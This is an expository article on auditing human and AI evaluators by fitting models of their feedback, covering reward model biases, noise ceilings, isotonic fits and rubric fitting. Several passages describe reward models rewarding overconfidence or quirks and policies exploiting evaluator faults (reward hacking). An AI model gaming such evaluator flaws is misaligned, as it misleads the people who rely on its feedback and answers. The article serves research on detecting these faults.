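# Auditing evaluators with learned models of their feedback

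## What it means to audit an evaluator through a model of its feedback

Many AI systems learn what counts as a good answer from an evaluator's verdicts on earlier answers. The evaluator may be a paid rater, a panel of specialists or another AI system. Similar verdicts decide which papers a conference accepts and what mark an essay gets. Verdicts have faults that are hard to see when examining one verdict at a time. An auditor can look for these faults through a model of the evaluator's feedback. The auditor trains the model to predict the verdicts, tests it on far more items than any person would review, and then checks whether the evaluator shares the faults found in the model.

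Hedged language is a well-documented case. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined public datasets that record which of two texts a rater preferred. Texts that expressed doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", won 9% less often than plain ones. A scoring model trained on those datasets had the same preference, but much more strongly. It gave plain openings to an answer an average score of 4.03, openings that stressed certainty 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86. Language models trained on human feedback expressed certainty more often than doubt, while their predecessors without that training did the reverse. Because these findings come from different systems, they are consistent with a causal chain but don't prove one. The harm is easier to show, since the models were wrong 47% of the time when they expressed certainty on multiple-choice questions, and participants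 in a trivia game relied on confident openings about 90% of the time.

In the same datasets, raters marked down doubt but also preferred plain texts to emphatic ones, so it would be too coarse to say that they like confidence. But the participants in the trivia game trusted a plain statement as much as an emphatic one, so a model that learns to drop its hedges will seem sure of everything. Later evidence suggests that raters do favour confidence. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. On a scale where 0 means no link with winning and 1 a perfect one, "more confident" scored 0.10 and "more factually correct" 0.11, while admitting uncertainty scored −0.05. These are correlations, and confident answers may be better in other ways too.

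Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, removed that doubt for the scoring models, though not for the people. They compared the scores for two copies of the same answer, one with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The models they tested favoured the copy with the higher stated confidence whether the answer was good or bad. Language models trained on human feedback also stated higher confidence than their predecessors. It is less clear whether their calibration got worse. In one of the team's training runs, accuracy on a test of common sense rose, and the gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.21 to 0.17.

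### Evaluators, reward models and policies

The evaluator is the person, panel or AI system under audit, and its feedback is the scores, choices and written critiques it gives. An evaluator model is trained to predict that feedback on new items. If developers use the model's scores to train another AI system, the model is called a reward model and the system in training is called the policy. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces the method from games and robotics in 2017 to text summaries in 2020 and then to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Gehrmann also points out that reward models do the same job as the automatic metrics researchers use to report quality, and that both have the weakness of picking up features that merely happen to accompany good work.

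Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has two steps, which *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) sets out in their usual form. Developers fit a reward model to pairs of answers in which an evaluator has chosen one. They then train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that the evaluator prefers a is

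P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting its scores to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.13 for a choice rated at 88% and 2.13 for one rated at 12%. Adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

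By this formula, the average gap of 5.89 points between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a 99.7% chance that the plain one wins. Raters' preference was not nearly that strong. The comparison is rough, because Zhou and colleagues gave the model only openings such as "I think it's", with no answer attached, while raters had judged whole texts. Still, part of the penalty for hedging may have come from the model rather than the people it was meant to imitate.

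Training can also amplify a small bias. According to earlier work collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), long answers are slightly more common among the winners in preference data, and RLHF greatly increases that skew.

### Three scores for one item

Take any item x: an answer, an essay, a paper. Three quantities describe how it fares.

- s(x) is its score by the intended standard, meaning whatever the evaluator is supposed to judge by, such as correctness or usefulness.
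- h(x) is the score the evaluator gives it on average, over many repetitions.
- m(x) is the score the evaluator model predicts.

Evaluator error is h(x) − s(x), and model error is m(x) − h(x). Their sum, m(x) − s(x), is the difference between the model's score and the truth. When evaluators only choose between items, h(x) is the score that would reproduce their long-run choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. These scores have no fixed zero, so an auditor can identify errors only in the difference between two items' scores.

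Random noise is part of neither error. A single verdict is h(x) plus a deviation that averages out over repetitions, such as the effect of tiredness or a misread line. Any deviation that doesn't average out is part of h(x). This matters in practice because careless verdicts can lean one way. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing the least self-consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Noise alone would rarely reverse a large majority.

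Models also vary by chance. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained with identical settings and data gave different scores to the same answer. All ten learned from the same evaluators, so evaluator error can't explain the differences. Some of the variation may be harmless, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, and averaging over several training runs removes more of it. Model error in the strict sense is the error that remains after averaging.

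Some invented numbers on a ten-point scale show why the two errors need separate names.

| Answer | s(x) | h(x) | m(x) | Evaluator error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 8 | +4 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | +4 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 4 | +4 | −4 |

The model gives answers A, B and C an 8, but only A deserves it. B is a poor answer that raters overrate, and the model reproduces their error. C is equally poor, but raters score it accurately, so the error comes from the model. Retraining the raters would therefore help with B but not with C. For D, the model's error cancels the raters' error, so comparing the model's score with the true score would not reveal that the raters are off by four points.

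OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real instance of this ambiguity. ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors far too often. OpenAI found that one reward signal, meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, tended to score answers with those words above answers to the same task without them in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. This finding is about m(x) and doesn't establish whether any evaluator liked goblins. Only new verdicts from the evaluators could distinguish a case like B from a case like C.

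### Blind spots, inconsistencies and quirks

The three faults auditors look for are easiest to define using a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of an item, x and x′, that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature.

A blind spot is a flaw that matters but doesn't change the evaluator's verdict. If x′ is x with the flaw added, s(x′) is lower than s(x), but h(x′) = h(x). In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a reward model for web pages at OpenAI and found that it preferred a page with broken buttons because the layout was better. This suggests a blind spot but doesn't establish one, because the two pages differed in more than their buttons. The raters behind the model had also been comparing looks, so they missed a serious flaw only if the standard requires a page that works. A stricter test would compare the verdicts on a single page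 before and after breaking its buttons.

An inconsistency is different feedback on the same or equivalent items. With one evaluator, it appears as noise around h(x), or as a gap between h(x) and h(x′) when the change from x to x′ should not affect the feedback. With two evaluators, it can also be a difference between their averages, h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent between the two rounds that the researchers kept only the "much better" ones for testing models.

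A quirk is a feature that earns undeserved credit, so s(x′) = s(x) but h(x′) > h(x). *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines the phrase "rather than", which has spread through research papers since people began using language models to help write them. In two datasets with human raters, answers containing the phrase had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of winning, with length held constant. Each of four reward models also scored real sentences containing it higher, on average, than copies in which a neutral clause of the same length replaced the "rather than" clause. The phrase is a quirk only where the contrast adds nothing, but three of the four models gave extra credit to clauses that one of two human readers had marked as annoying.

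Different evaluators can have opposite quirks. The raters in the opening case penalized hedges, but GPT-4V, an AI judge, seems to reward them. In the comparisons it labelled for a dataset examined in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected answers of similar length.

### Why question a model

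One reason to query a model of evaluators, even when the evaluators themselves are available, is that it costs less. The dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) required 3,603 annotators in five countries, at hourly rates between $28 and $90, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations. Asking those people ten thousand more questions would mean another round of hiring, while running the questions through a reward model is a short computing job.

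An auditor can also use a model to make comparisons that would not work in a human study. Leng and colleagues could have a model score the same answer twice, changing only the stated confidence. Because the model is fixed, any change in the score comes from that edit. A person who saw both versions together would guess the purpose, and a person who saw them a week apart might have changed their mind for other reasons.

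A model fitted to many verdicts also averages out their noise, so a weak but consistent leaning may stand out more clearly in m(x) than in the raw votes. Sodhi and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a system to write rubrics (lists of judging criteria) that reproduce preferences. Rubrics fitted to a reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, against about 64% for rubrics fitted to users' own votes. They attribute the difference to smoothing. The comparison may be unfair, though, because elsewhere in the same work accuracy means agreement with the reward model, which would favor the rubrics fitted to its labels.

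An ordinary reward model smooths over variation in the feedback and returns a single number with no indication of its uncertainty. A score on which all raters agree can therefore look the same as an average of conflicting ratings. An auditor who cares about inconsistency has to examine the evaluator's repeated verdicts on the same item.

### The need for an outside standard

Feedback carries information about h(x), and a model of the feedback yields m(x), but neither gives s(x). Suppose raters score hedged answers two points below plain ones. An auditor could conclude that the two kinds are equally good and raters have a two-point error, or that hedged answers really are two points worse and raters have no error. Both accounts predict the same votes, so neither a model fitted to the votes nor more data of the same kind can show which is right.

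Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved a general version for panels of judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They write each judge's score as true quality, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error that depends on the answer. For any quantity c(x) that averages zero over the answers, adding c(x) to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. An error that all judges share therefore cannot be detected from their scores. Adding more judges does not help, because disagreement among them reflects only the errors they do not share.

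Developers usually test a reward model by measuring its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that this test is appealing partly because it needs only preference labels and no access to the true reward. But as Sodhi and colleagues write, "human preferences are not automatically human intent." Because the test relies only on preference labels, it can detect the model's errors but not the evaluator's. Answer B in the table would pass this test.

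So an audit needs an outside standard, such as an answer key, a program that clicks every button, or a mistake the auditor planted. In the hedging case, the standard was a list of correct answers and a record of how people acted on what they read. A second evaluator also works if it does not share the first one's biases. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) gives a formula for the error when it does. If λ is the extent to which the audit's grader shares the bias of the judge used in development, the audit overstates the improvement, on average, by λ times the increase in the system's appeal to that bias. For example, if a system's true quality rises by one point and its appeal to the judge's bias rises by three, a grader with λ = 1 reports a gain of four points, one with λ = 0.5 reports 2.5, and an independent one reports one point. Using a grader from a different company does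 not guarantee independence, because the same things can mislead judges from different model families. Outside standards also have errors, and Afrin and Shihab recommend using two that would fail for different reasons, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

### The steps of an audit

1. The auditor writes down the intended standard and chooses an outside check on it.
2. The auditor collects feedback, repeating some items to measure noise, and fits an evaluator model.
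3. Held-out feedback shows how closely m(x) follows h(x), and where it strays.
4. The auditor turns the model's behaviour into statements that people can check, such as "hedged answers lose points".
5. Counterfactual pairs test each statement on the model, in a search for blind spots and quirks.
6. The evaluators judge the most telling pairs themselves, which separates their errors from the model's.
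7. The outside check settles whether a confirmed leaning is a fault or a sound judgement.
8. The auditor estimates which faults a policy would exploit in training, and decides whether to repair the instructions, the data or the model.

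## Collecting feedback and fitting a model of the evaluator

An auditor can refit an evaluator model in an afternoon, but getting the same raters back is slow and sometimes impossible, so details not recorded in the first round are usually lost for good. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two such gaps in well-known datasets of preferences between AI-generated images. The public release of ImageReward doesn't show which rater gave which ranking, so nobody can use it to find a rater with unusual taste. HPSv2's training set has only one rater per comparison, so it can't show how often raters disagree.

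### What to record

Recording a code for each rater lets an auditor separate one person's habits from the group's. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two experienced ones for the third round of labelling. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, the other two in 30.0% and 24.7%. If all three labelled equally many items, the pooled rate was about 40%, and a model trained on the pooled labels would learn that rate even though it matches none of the annotators. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar spread among professional designers, who flagged "major" errors in between 3% and 26% of images. Rater codes let an auditor estimate each person's threshold for applying a label. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats shifted thresholds separately from the arbitrary labels that people give when tired or inattentive, and the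 two are hard to tell apart without rater codes.

The order of presentation can affect verdicts within a pair and across a session. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had GPT-3.5 judge every pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice flipped. This keeps position bias out of the training data, but an auditor should store both verdicts, because the flips are evidence that the evaluator has this bias. Standards also drift over time. One of Zamaraeva and colleagues' two annotators marked 5.6% of the sentences from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. The sentences came in random order, so the drift affected old and new papers about equally. If all the older papers had come first, the drift would have looked like a change in how people write.

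Having raters judge the same items twice measures the noise in their feedback, as long as they don't simply remember their first answers. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then judged some pairs again after a long delay with the responses swapped. No repeated score changed by more than one point. The study also included pairs of identical responses to catch careless raters. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled the same material before and after a long annotation job. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though some of that change may reflect growing skill rather than noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends also repeating items with different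 wording, to test whether a preference depends on how the question is phrased.

Separate scores for each criterion show where raters agree. In the similarity study, alpha was 0.61 for form, 0.33 for meaning and 0.37 for overall similarity, so the overall score alone would have hidden the higher agreement on form. To learn how evaluators combine criteria, an auditor needs the criterion scores and the overall score from the same rater on the same item. The designers in Zhu and colleagues' study judged nine criteria, but each on a separate set of 80 prompts, so their judgments can't be used to learn how they combine criteria.

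Written critiques help to distinguish mistakes from real differences of opinion. *VariErr NLI* (2024) used 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, explained each label, and then reviewed their own and each other's explanations. After the review, far more of the items had a single label, so part of the apparent difference of opinion had been error. Critiques can also reveal that a rater is answering a different question, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative", which consistency tests would not detect.

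The auditor also needs to know how items were selected and assigned to raters. If every rater judges different items, the auditor can't tell a harsh rater from a weak batch without adding a set of items that raters share. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which compares chatbot answers written with and without a user's stored personal details, used a language model to screen 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 in which those details made the most difference. A model fitted to the resulting judgements describes cases where personal details make a large difference and may fail on everyday ones.

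If a reward model will learn from choices between answers, the audit should collect choices, because scores and choices often disagree. Bansal and colleagues collected both for the same answers, and the order implied by the scores disagreed with the choices in 58% of comparisons for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5. Not all of these are reversals, because the figures include cases with a tie in one format and a preference in the other. But evaluators do seem to apply different standards in the two formats. In some comparisons, people gave the denser answer a higher score but chose the more accurate one.

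### A linear model of the judge

The oldest model of an evaluator is a weighted sum. In policy capturing, a method from psychology, a judge rates many cases described by the same numerical cues, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings. Replacing the judge with the fitted weights is called judgmental bootstrapping.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, applied this to 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scale scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted 11 weights per psychologist without using the patients' actual diagnoses, then checked both psychologists and models against those diagnoses. For 86% of the psychologists, the model was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated, though the average correlation with the diagnoses rose only from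 0.28 to 0.31. Models fitted to a tenth of the patients were still more accurate than their psychologists on the remaining patients in 72% of comparisons.

A formula shows where the gain comes from:

judge's accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

model's accuracy = G·Rₑ

Here Rₛ measures how well the weights reproduce the judge's ratings, and Rₑ how well the best possible weights predict the diagnoses. G is the correlation between the predictions of the two sets of weights. C is the correlation between what the two sets leave unexplained, so it captures any valid insight that a weighted sum misses. The averages were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The judge's departures from the weights reduce the judge's own accuracy to 0.24, and nonlinear insight adds back only 0.05.

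For an audit, the errors that a model keeps are more useful than those it removes. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings had already removed most of the random error, and modelling that average brought no improvement (0.33 against 0.35). Neither step removes misconceptions that the judges share. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who point out that if judges give some information the wrong weight, their model will too. An audit depends on the model reproducing these errors, though they are a drawback for anyone who wants better diagnoses.

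A model can predict outcomes better than the judge without capturing how the judge decides. Dawes (1972) reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even random weights outperform real judges when each cue moves steadily with the outcome. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes argued that equal weights can too. An auditor should therefore test whether the model predicts the judge's ratings on new cases.

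### How a linear fit can reverse what matters

Even a model that predicts well can mislead someone who treats its weights as measures of importance. Kitch and Shah (2026) prove in *Learning What Evaluators Value* that the weights can put two criteria in the wrong order. Their proof uses two yes/no criteria, such as whether an engineering proposal is feasible and whether it is novel. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 to a proposal that is both, 0.25 to one that is only feasible, and 0 to any other. Feasibility matters more to this evaluator, but with the invented counts below, a least-squares fit without a constant term gives feasibility a weight of 0.31 and novelty a weight of 0.63.

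| Proposal | Number in the data | Evaluator's score | Linear model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible and novel | 100 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Feasible only | 100 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Novel only | 10 | 0 | 0.63 |

The evaluator rewards the combination of novelty and feasibility, which a weighted sum can't express, so the fit has to assign the extra 0.75 to one criterion or the other. The hundred feasible-only proposals keep the feasibility weight close to 0.25, while only ten proposals count against a large novelty weight, so most of the bonus goes to novelty. With 100 proposals of each kind, the weights would be 0.50 for feasibility and 0.25 for novelty, which is the right order.

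A model that estimates each combination separately would get the order right even from the lopsided data. But if the data had no novel-only proposals, a more flexible model wouldn't help. The linear fit would then match every observed score perfectly and still give novelty three times the weight of feasibility. Kitch and Shah's method fills such gaps with the midpoint of the range that neighbouring scores allow. Here that would give a novel-only proposal 0.5, twice the score of a feasible-only one. Only new feedback on novel-only proposals could correct the mistake.

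More elaborate versions of the linear model don't solve the problem in general. Kitch and Shah prove that even models that rescale each criterion nonlinearly and multiply criteria together have an error on some evaluators that more data can't reduce. Researchers also seldom check whether linearity holds. In a survey that Kitch and Shah cite, only 15 of 83 biomedical papers that needed to test for linearity did so directly.

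### Assuming only that a better score never hurts

Kitch and Shah replace linearity with a weaker assumption, which is that raising one criterion's score while the others stay the same never lowers the overall score. Functions with this property are called isotonic, and they can express thresholds, diminishing returns and bonuses for combinations. Their flexibility is a risk when data are scarce, because an isotonic fit can bend towards random error. The method therefore pulls the isotonic function f towards a linear function g, and fits the two together to minimise

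average of (f(x) − y)² over the evaluations + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))² over the distinct combinations of criterion scores

where x is an item's criterion scores and y its overall score. The first term penalises errors on the data, and the second penalises departures from a weighted sum. When λ is zero the fit is purely isotonic, and when λ is infinite it is linear. To choose λ, Kitch and Shah fit the model with 20 different values on three quarters of the data, keep the value with the smallest error on the remaining quarter, and refit on everything.

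The chosen value of λ depends partly on the amount of data. For four sets of hotel reviews, each with at least 197,000 reviews, λ was at most 0.016. For 89 evaluations of robot designs by specialists in both robotics and aerospace, λ was infinite, so the method reduced to linear regression. For the full set of 3,850 design evaluations, λ was 8, and the method predicted no better than linear regression.

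Kitch and Shah prove that if the evaluator is linear, the method's worst-case error is at most a constant factor larger than that of linear regression, where the constant depends on how many values of λ the auditor tries. They also prove that for any isotonic evaluator, the error goes to zero as data accumulate, provided every combination of scores can occur. The bound on this error shrinks slowly, at a rate of roughly N^(−1/d) for N evaluations and d criteria. Halving it takes about four times as much data with two criteria and 64 times as much with six.

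In simulations with two criteria, the method and linear regression did about equally well when the evaluator was linear. The difference was largest for Leontief preferences, a model from economics in which the overall score depends only on the criterion with the lowest weighted score. There, the linear model's error was 1.2 times as large as the method's at 50 samples and over 13 times as large at 1,000. For the nonlinear evaluators, linear regression stopped improving at about 400 samples because no weighted sum can express their rules.

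Tripadvisor users score hotels on value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality, and also give an overall rating. Kitch and Shah divide a model's average squared error on held-out reviews into two parts. Irreducible error is the lowest error that any isotonic function of the six scores could achieve on those reviews, and reducible error is the rest.

| Reviews | Prediction error, linear | Prediction error, Kitch and Shah | Reduction | Reducible error, linear | Reducible error, Kitch and Shah | Reduction |
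|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2019 | 0.245 | 0.217 | 11.6% | 0.041 | 0.013 | 69.1% |
| Business | 0.209 | 0.192 | 8.0% | 0.031 | 0.014 | 54.6% |
| Couples | 0.176 | 0.161 | 8.0% | 0.026 | 0.012 | 54.2% |
| Families | 0.219 | 0.200 | 8.3% | 0.030 | 0.011 | 61.3% |

The two reductions differ so much because most of the error is irreducible. In the first row, the method removes 0.028 of the error and leaves 0.217, of which 0.204 is irreducible. The 0.028 is about two thirds of the reducible error but only a ninth of the total.

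Someone who only wants to predict hotel ratings therefore gains little over linear regression. The improvement does matter to an auditor, who wants the function itself. With the other criteria held at three stars, raising service from one star to two had a large effect on the overall rating, while raising it from four to five had almost none. A linear model misses this difference because it gives every extra star the same value. The improvement seems to come more from dropping linearity than from this particular algorithm, since an isotonic neural network came within 0.002 of the algorithm's reducible error on all four sets, but the network did much worse on simulated Leontief preferences.

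What counts as "irreducible" depends on the model's inputs. Here it includes travellers' own inconsistency, differences in taste between travellers, and everything about a stay that the six scores leave out. Kitch and Shah suggest adding the written reviews to explain more of it, and use the same quantity to compare the consistency of human and AI peer reviewers.

The isotonic assumption also hides the fault of an evaluator that marks papers down for being clearer, because an isotonic model can't represent that pattern. An auditor should therefore compare the result with an unconstrained fit. The assumption doesn't suit raw features such as length either, where more may be better only up to a point.

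### Models that read the item itself

Linear and isotonic models need someone to score the criteria first. A neural reward model takes the text or image directly, so it can learn features that nobody thought to list, such as hedging or mentions of goblins. The usual training objective for choices is the Bradley–Terry penalty. For scores, Bansal and colleagues rescaled ratings from 1–7 to 0–1 and minimised the squared difference between the model's output and the rating. They dropped ties from the choice data because the standard objective can't use them. An auditor should keep the ties, because they are a good place to look for blind spots.

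These models need a lot of feedback, and it is hard to tell how they reach their predictions. Bansal and colleagues trained theirs on about 71,000 judgements from GPT-3.5, which cost $750 to collect, and used their 6,000 human judgements only for analysis and evaluation. A ready-made reward model is an alternative, but it reflects other people's feedback. None of the nine ready-made systems that Zhu and colleagues tested reached 0.55 agreement with the majority of five designers, while a small network trained on the designers' own judgements reached 0.611.

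An auditor with little data can combine a language model with a linear one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model read examples of people's choices and proposed criteria. An automated evaluator then compared each pair of answers on about a dozen features, and a regression learned the weights. Fitted to subsets of 291 pairs, the regression predicted the choices of unseen participants with 72.8% accuracy, against 59.6% for an AI judge asked directly and 58.8% for ready-made reward models. The weights are easy to read, but any errors in the feature scores carry over into them.

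An auditor can fit any of these models to a single rater or to a group. Separate models make sense when each rater is consistent but raters differ, as in the similarity study. However, there is usually too little data per rater, since a few dozen verdicts may be enough to fit a handful of weights but not a neural network. One compromise is a shared model with a separate threshold for each rater. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* adds that developers should check whether a person has stable preferences before modeling them.

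*On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2022) models a person who says only whether an algorithm's decision is fair. It assumes the person forms a private judgement and objects when the algorithm's output differs from it by at least ε. The fitted model can then supply verdicts on cases the person never saw. The approach was tested on feedback from 400 people about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. One step in the paper's proofs is useful for any evaluator model. If the model's score m(x) is within ε of the evaluator's score h(x) for both versions of a counterfactual pair, a gap of more than 2ε between the model's scores guarantees a gap in the same direction between the evaluator's. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model's scores are within ε for a particular pair.

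A language model can also learn to write the critique that the evaluator would write. It is trained on items paired with real critiques, learning to predict each successive word of the critique. Its output shows which points the evaluator tends to raise, and if it leaves out a known flaw, the evaluator may leave it out too. Such a model is harder to test than one that outputs a score, because two critiques can make the same point in different words. The reason given in a critique may also not be what determined the score. And if raters' first explanations contain mistakes, as they did in *VariErr NLI*, the model will learn to repeat them.

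### The noise ceiling

An accuracy of 75% on held-out choices may be poor or excellent, depending on how consistent the evaluator is. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy that any evaluator model could reach. Suppose a rater judges the same pairs twice and makes the same choice 80% of the time. Suppose also that the rater has a usual choice for each pair and makes it with probability p on each occasion. The two verdicts match if both are the usual choice or neither is, so

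p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8

which gives p = (1 + √0.6)/2, or about 0.887. A perfect model would always predict the usual choice and would be right 88.7% of the time. One that reached 85% would have little left to learn.

This calculation assumes two-way choices without ties, accuracy measured against single verdicts, and independent errors in a rater's two rounds. Raters who remember their first answers will repeat themselves too often, which makes the estimated ceiling too high. Raters who pick the left-hand answer whenever they are unsure have the same effect, unless the auditor swaps the order between rounds. The calculation also assumes that each rater's usual choice stays the same in both rounds. If raters are still learning, they will repeat themselves less often, and the estimate will be too low.

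The least realistic assumption is that errors are equally likely on every pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates human labels with more errors on pairs that are close in quality, and real raters also seem to make more errors on such pairs. In the three-day repeat test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same answer again for 73.9% of the pairs where they had first rated it "much better", but only 58.6% of those where they had rated it "slightly better".

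For a given repeat rate, errors that are uneven across pairs can only lower the ceiling. Suppose a rater is certain about 60% of pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. This rater also repeats 80% of choices, but no model can predict a coin toss, so the ceiling is 80%. In general, if p is the probability of the rater's more likely choice on a pair, then q = 2p − 1 is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for certainty. The repeat rate is (1 + the average of q²)/2, and the ceiling is (1 + the average of q)/2. The average of q can't be smaller than the average of q² or larger than its square root. A repeat rate of 80% therefore puts the ceiling between 80% and 88.7%, and the simple formula gives the top of that range.

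The same formula gives a ceiling of at most 84.6% for the 73.9% repeat rate, which makes the memory-aware model's 72.8% accuracy look more respectable. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 46 comparisons by ten people, and sampling error alone would allow a ceiling anywhere from about 74% to 93%. The model's realistic ceiling is probably lower, since it was predicting the choices of people whose individual tastes it had no way to learn.

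The ceiling also depends on what the model has to predict, because an average of many ratings is less noisy than a single one. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates that the highest possible correlation between a model's predictions and people's ratings of how safe a place looks is 0.366 for a single rating per image, 0.780 for the average of ten and 0.870 for the average of twenty. Results from datasets with different numbers of raters per item are therefore not directly comparable. With about seven ratings per image, the study's own model reached only 35% of its ceiling, so noise in the ratings was not its main problem.

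Some published ceilings on model accuracy aren't strict limits. Zhu and colleagues compare their model's accuracy of 0.611 with a "single-rater ceiling" of 0.741, based on how well one designer's verdicts match those of the others. A model could in principle exceed this ceiling, because one designer's verdicts contain noise that a model can average out, as Goldberg's models did.

Estimating the ceiling from the same verdicts that test the model would be circular. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, one to set the ceiling and the other to test the model. If a model beats the ceiling by more than chance allows, the paper treats the result as a warning that the ceiling is too low, that test labels have leaked into the training data, or that the two calculations don't match, rather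 than as evidence of superhuman performance.

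## Turning the fitted model into statements people can check

A model that predicts an evaluator's verdicts well can still be as hard to understand as the evaluator. A neural reward model has millions of weights or more, and none of them stands for a rule such as "hedged answers lose points". An auditor needs such rules because other people can check them on new items.

Knowing which parts of an item affect the score isn't enough. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, tried a common technique, the saliency map, on a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph. The map, which marks the pixels that most influence the estimate, covered almost the whole face. A saliency map also doesn't show how changing a feature would affect the output. It can show that whiskers matter to a program that recognises cats, but not whether longer whiskers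 make the program more likely to call an animal a cat. More readable results have come from fitting a rubric to the model, generating pairs of items with different predicted verdicts, and searching the feedback for recurring features.

### Fitting a rubric to a reward model

In March 2026, Sodhi and colleagues published ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), which searches for a rubric that leads an AI judge to prefer the same answers as a reward model. The judge is a language model that reads a rubric and a pair of answers, and its output gives a probability that the first is better. Only the rubric changes during the search, so the rubric that brings the judge closest to the reward model can serve as a description of what the reward model prefers.

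ARGO measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the reward model gives the first answer a probability p of winning and the judge gives it q, the penalty for that pair is

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and the best rubric is the one with the lowest average penalty. Suppose the reward model puts the first answer's chances at 90%. The penalty is zero if the judge also arrives at 90%, 0.23 if it arrives at 60%, and 1.76 if it arrives at 10%. If the reward model is undecided, at 50%, a judge at 90% incurs a penalty of 0.51. A good rubric therefore has to reproduce the close calls as well as the clear preferences.

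The search repeats four steps:

1. A second language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics, with any criteria it likes and usually a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to pairs from the training data, and the rubric earns a score for how well the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the writer so that it produces high-scoring rubrics more often.
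4. The results of earlier attempts go into a rewritten prompt for the writer.

Over about 1,000 rounds, the rubrics for one group of raters became simpler. Early ones had elaborate rules, such as capping the overall score at 3 for any answer with an invented citation. Later ones dropped most of the caps and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria. They predicted the reward model's choices better, but they may be less transparent, because more of each verdict depends on how the judge weighs the criteria.

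Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models for two groups. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, while population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for A put relevance and concrete output ahead of accuracy, and described usable content such as code or lists as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident, and listed a possible penalty for refusing to guess. The rubric for B listed delivering exactly what the user asked for, with few extras, first and factual accuracy second. It penalised invented details, menus of options, and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email.

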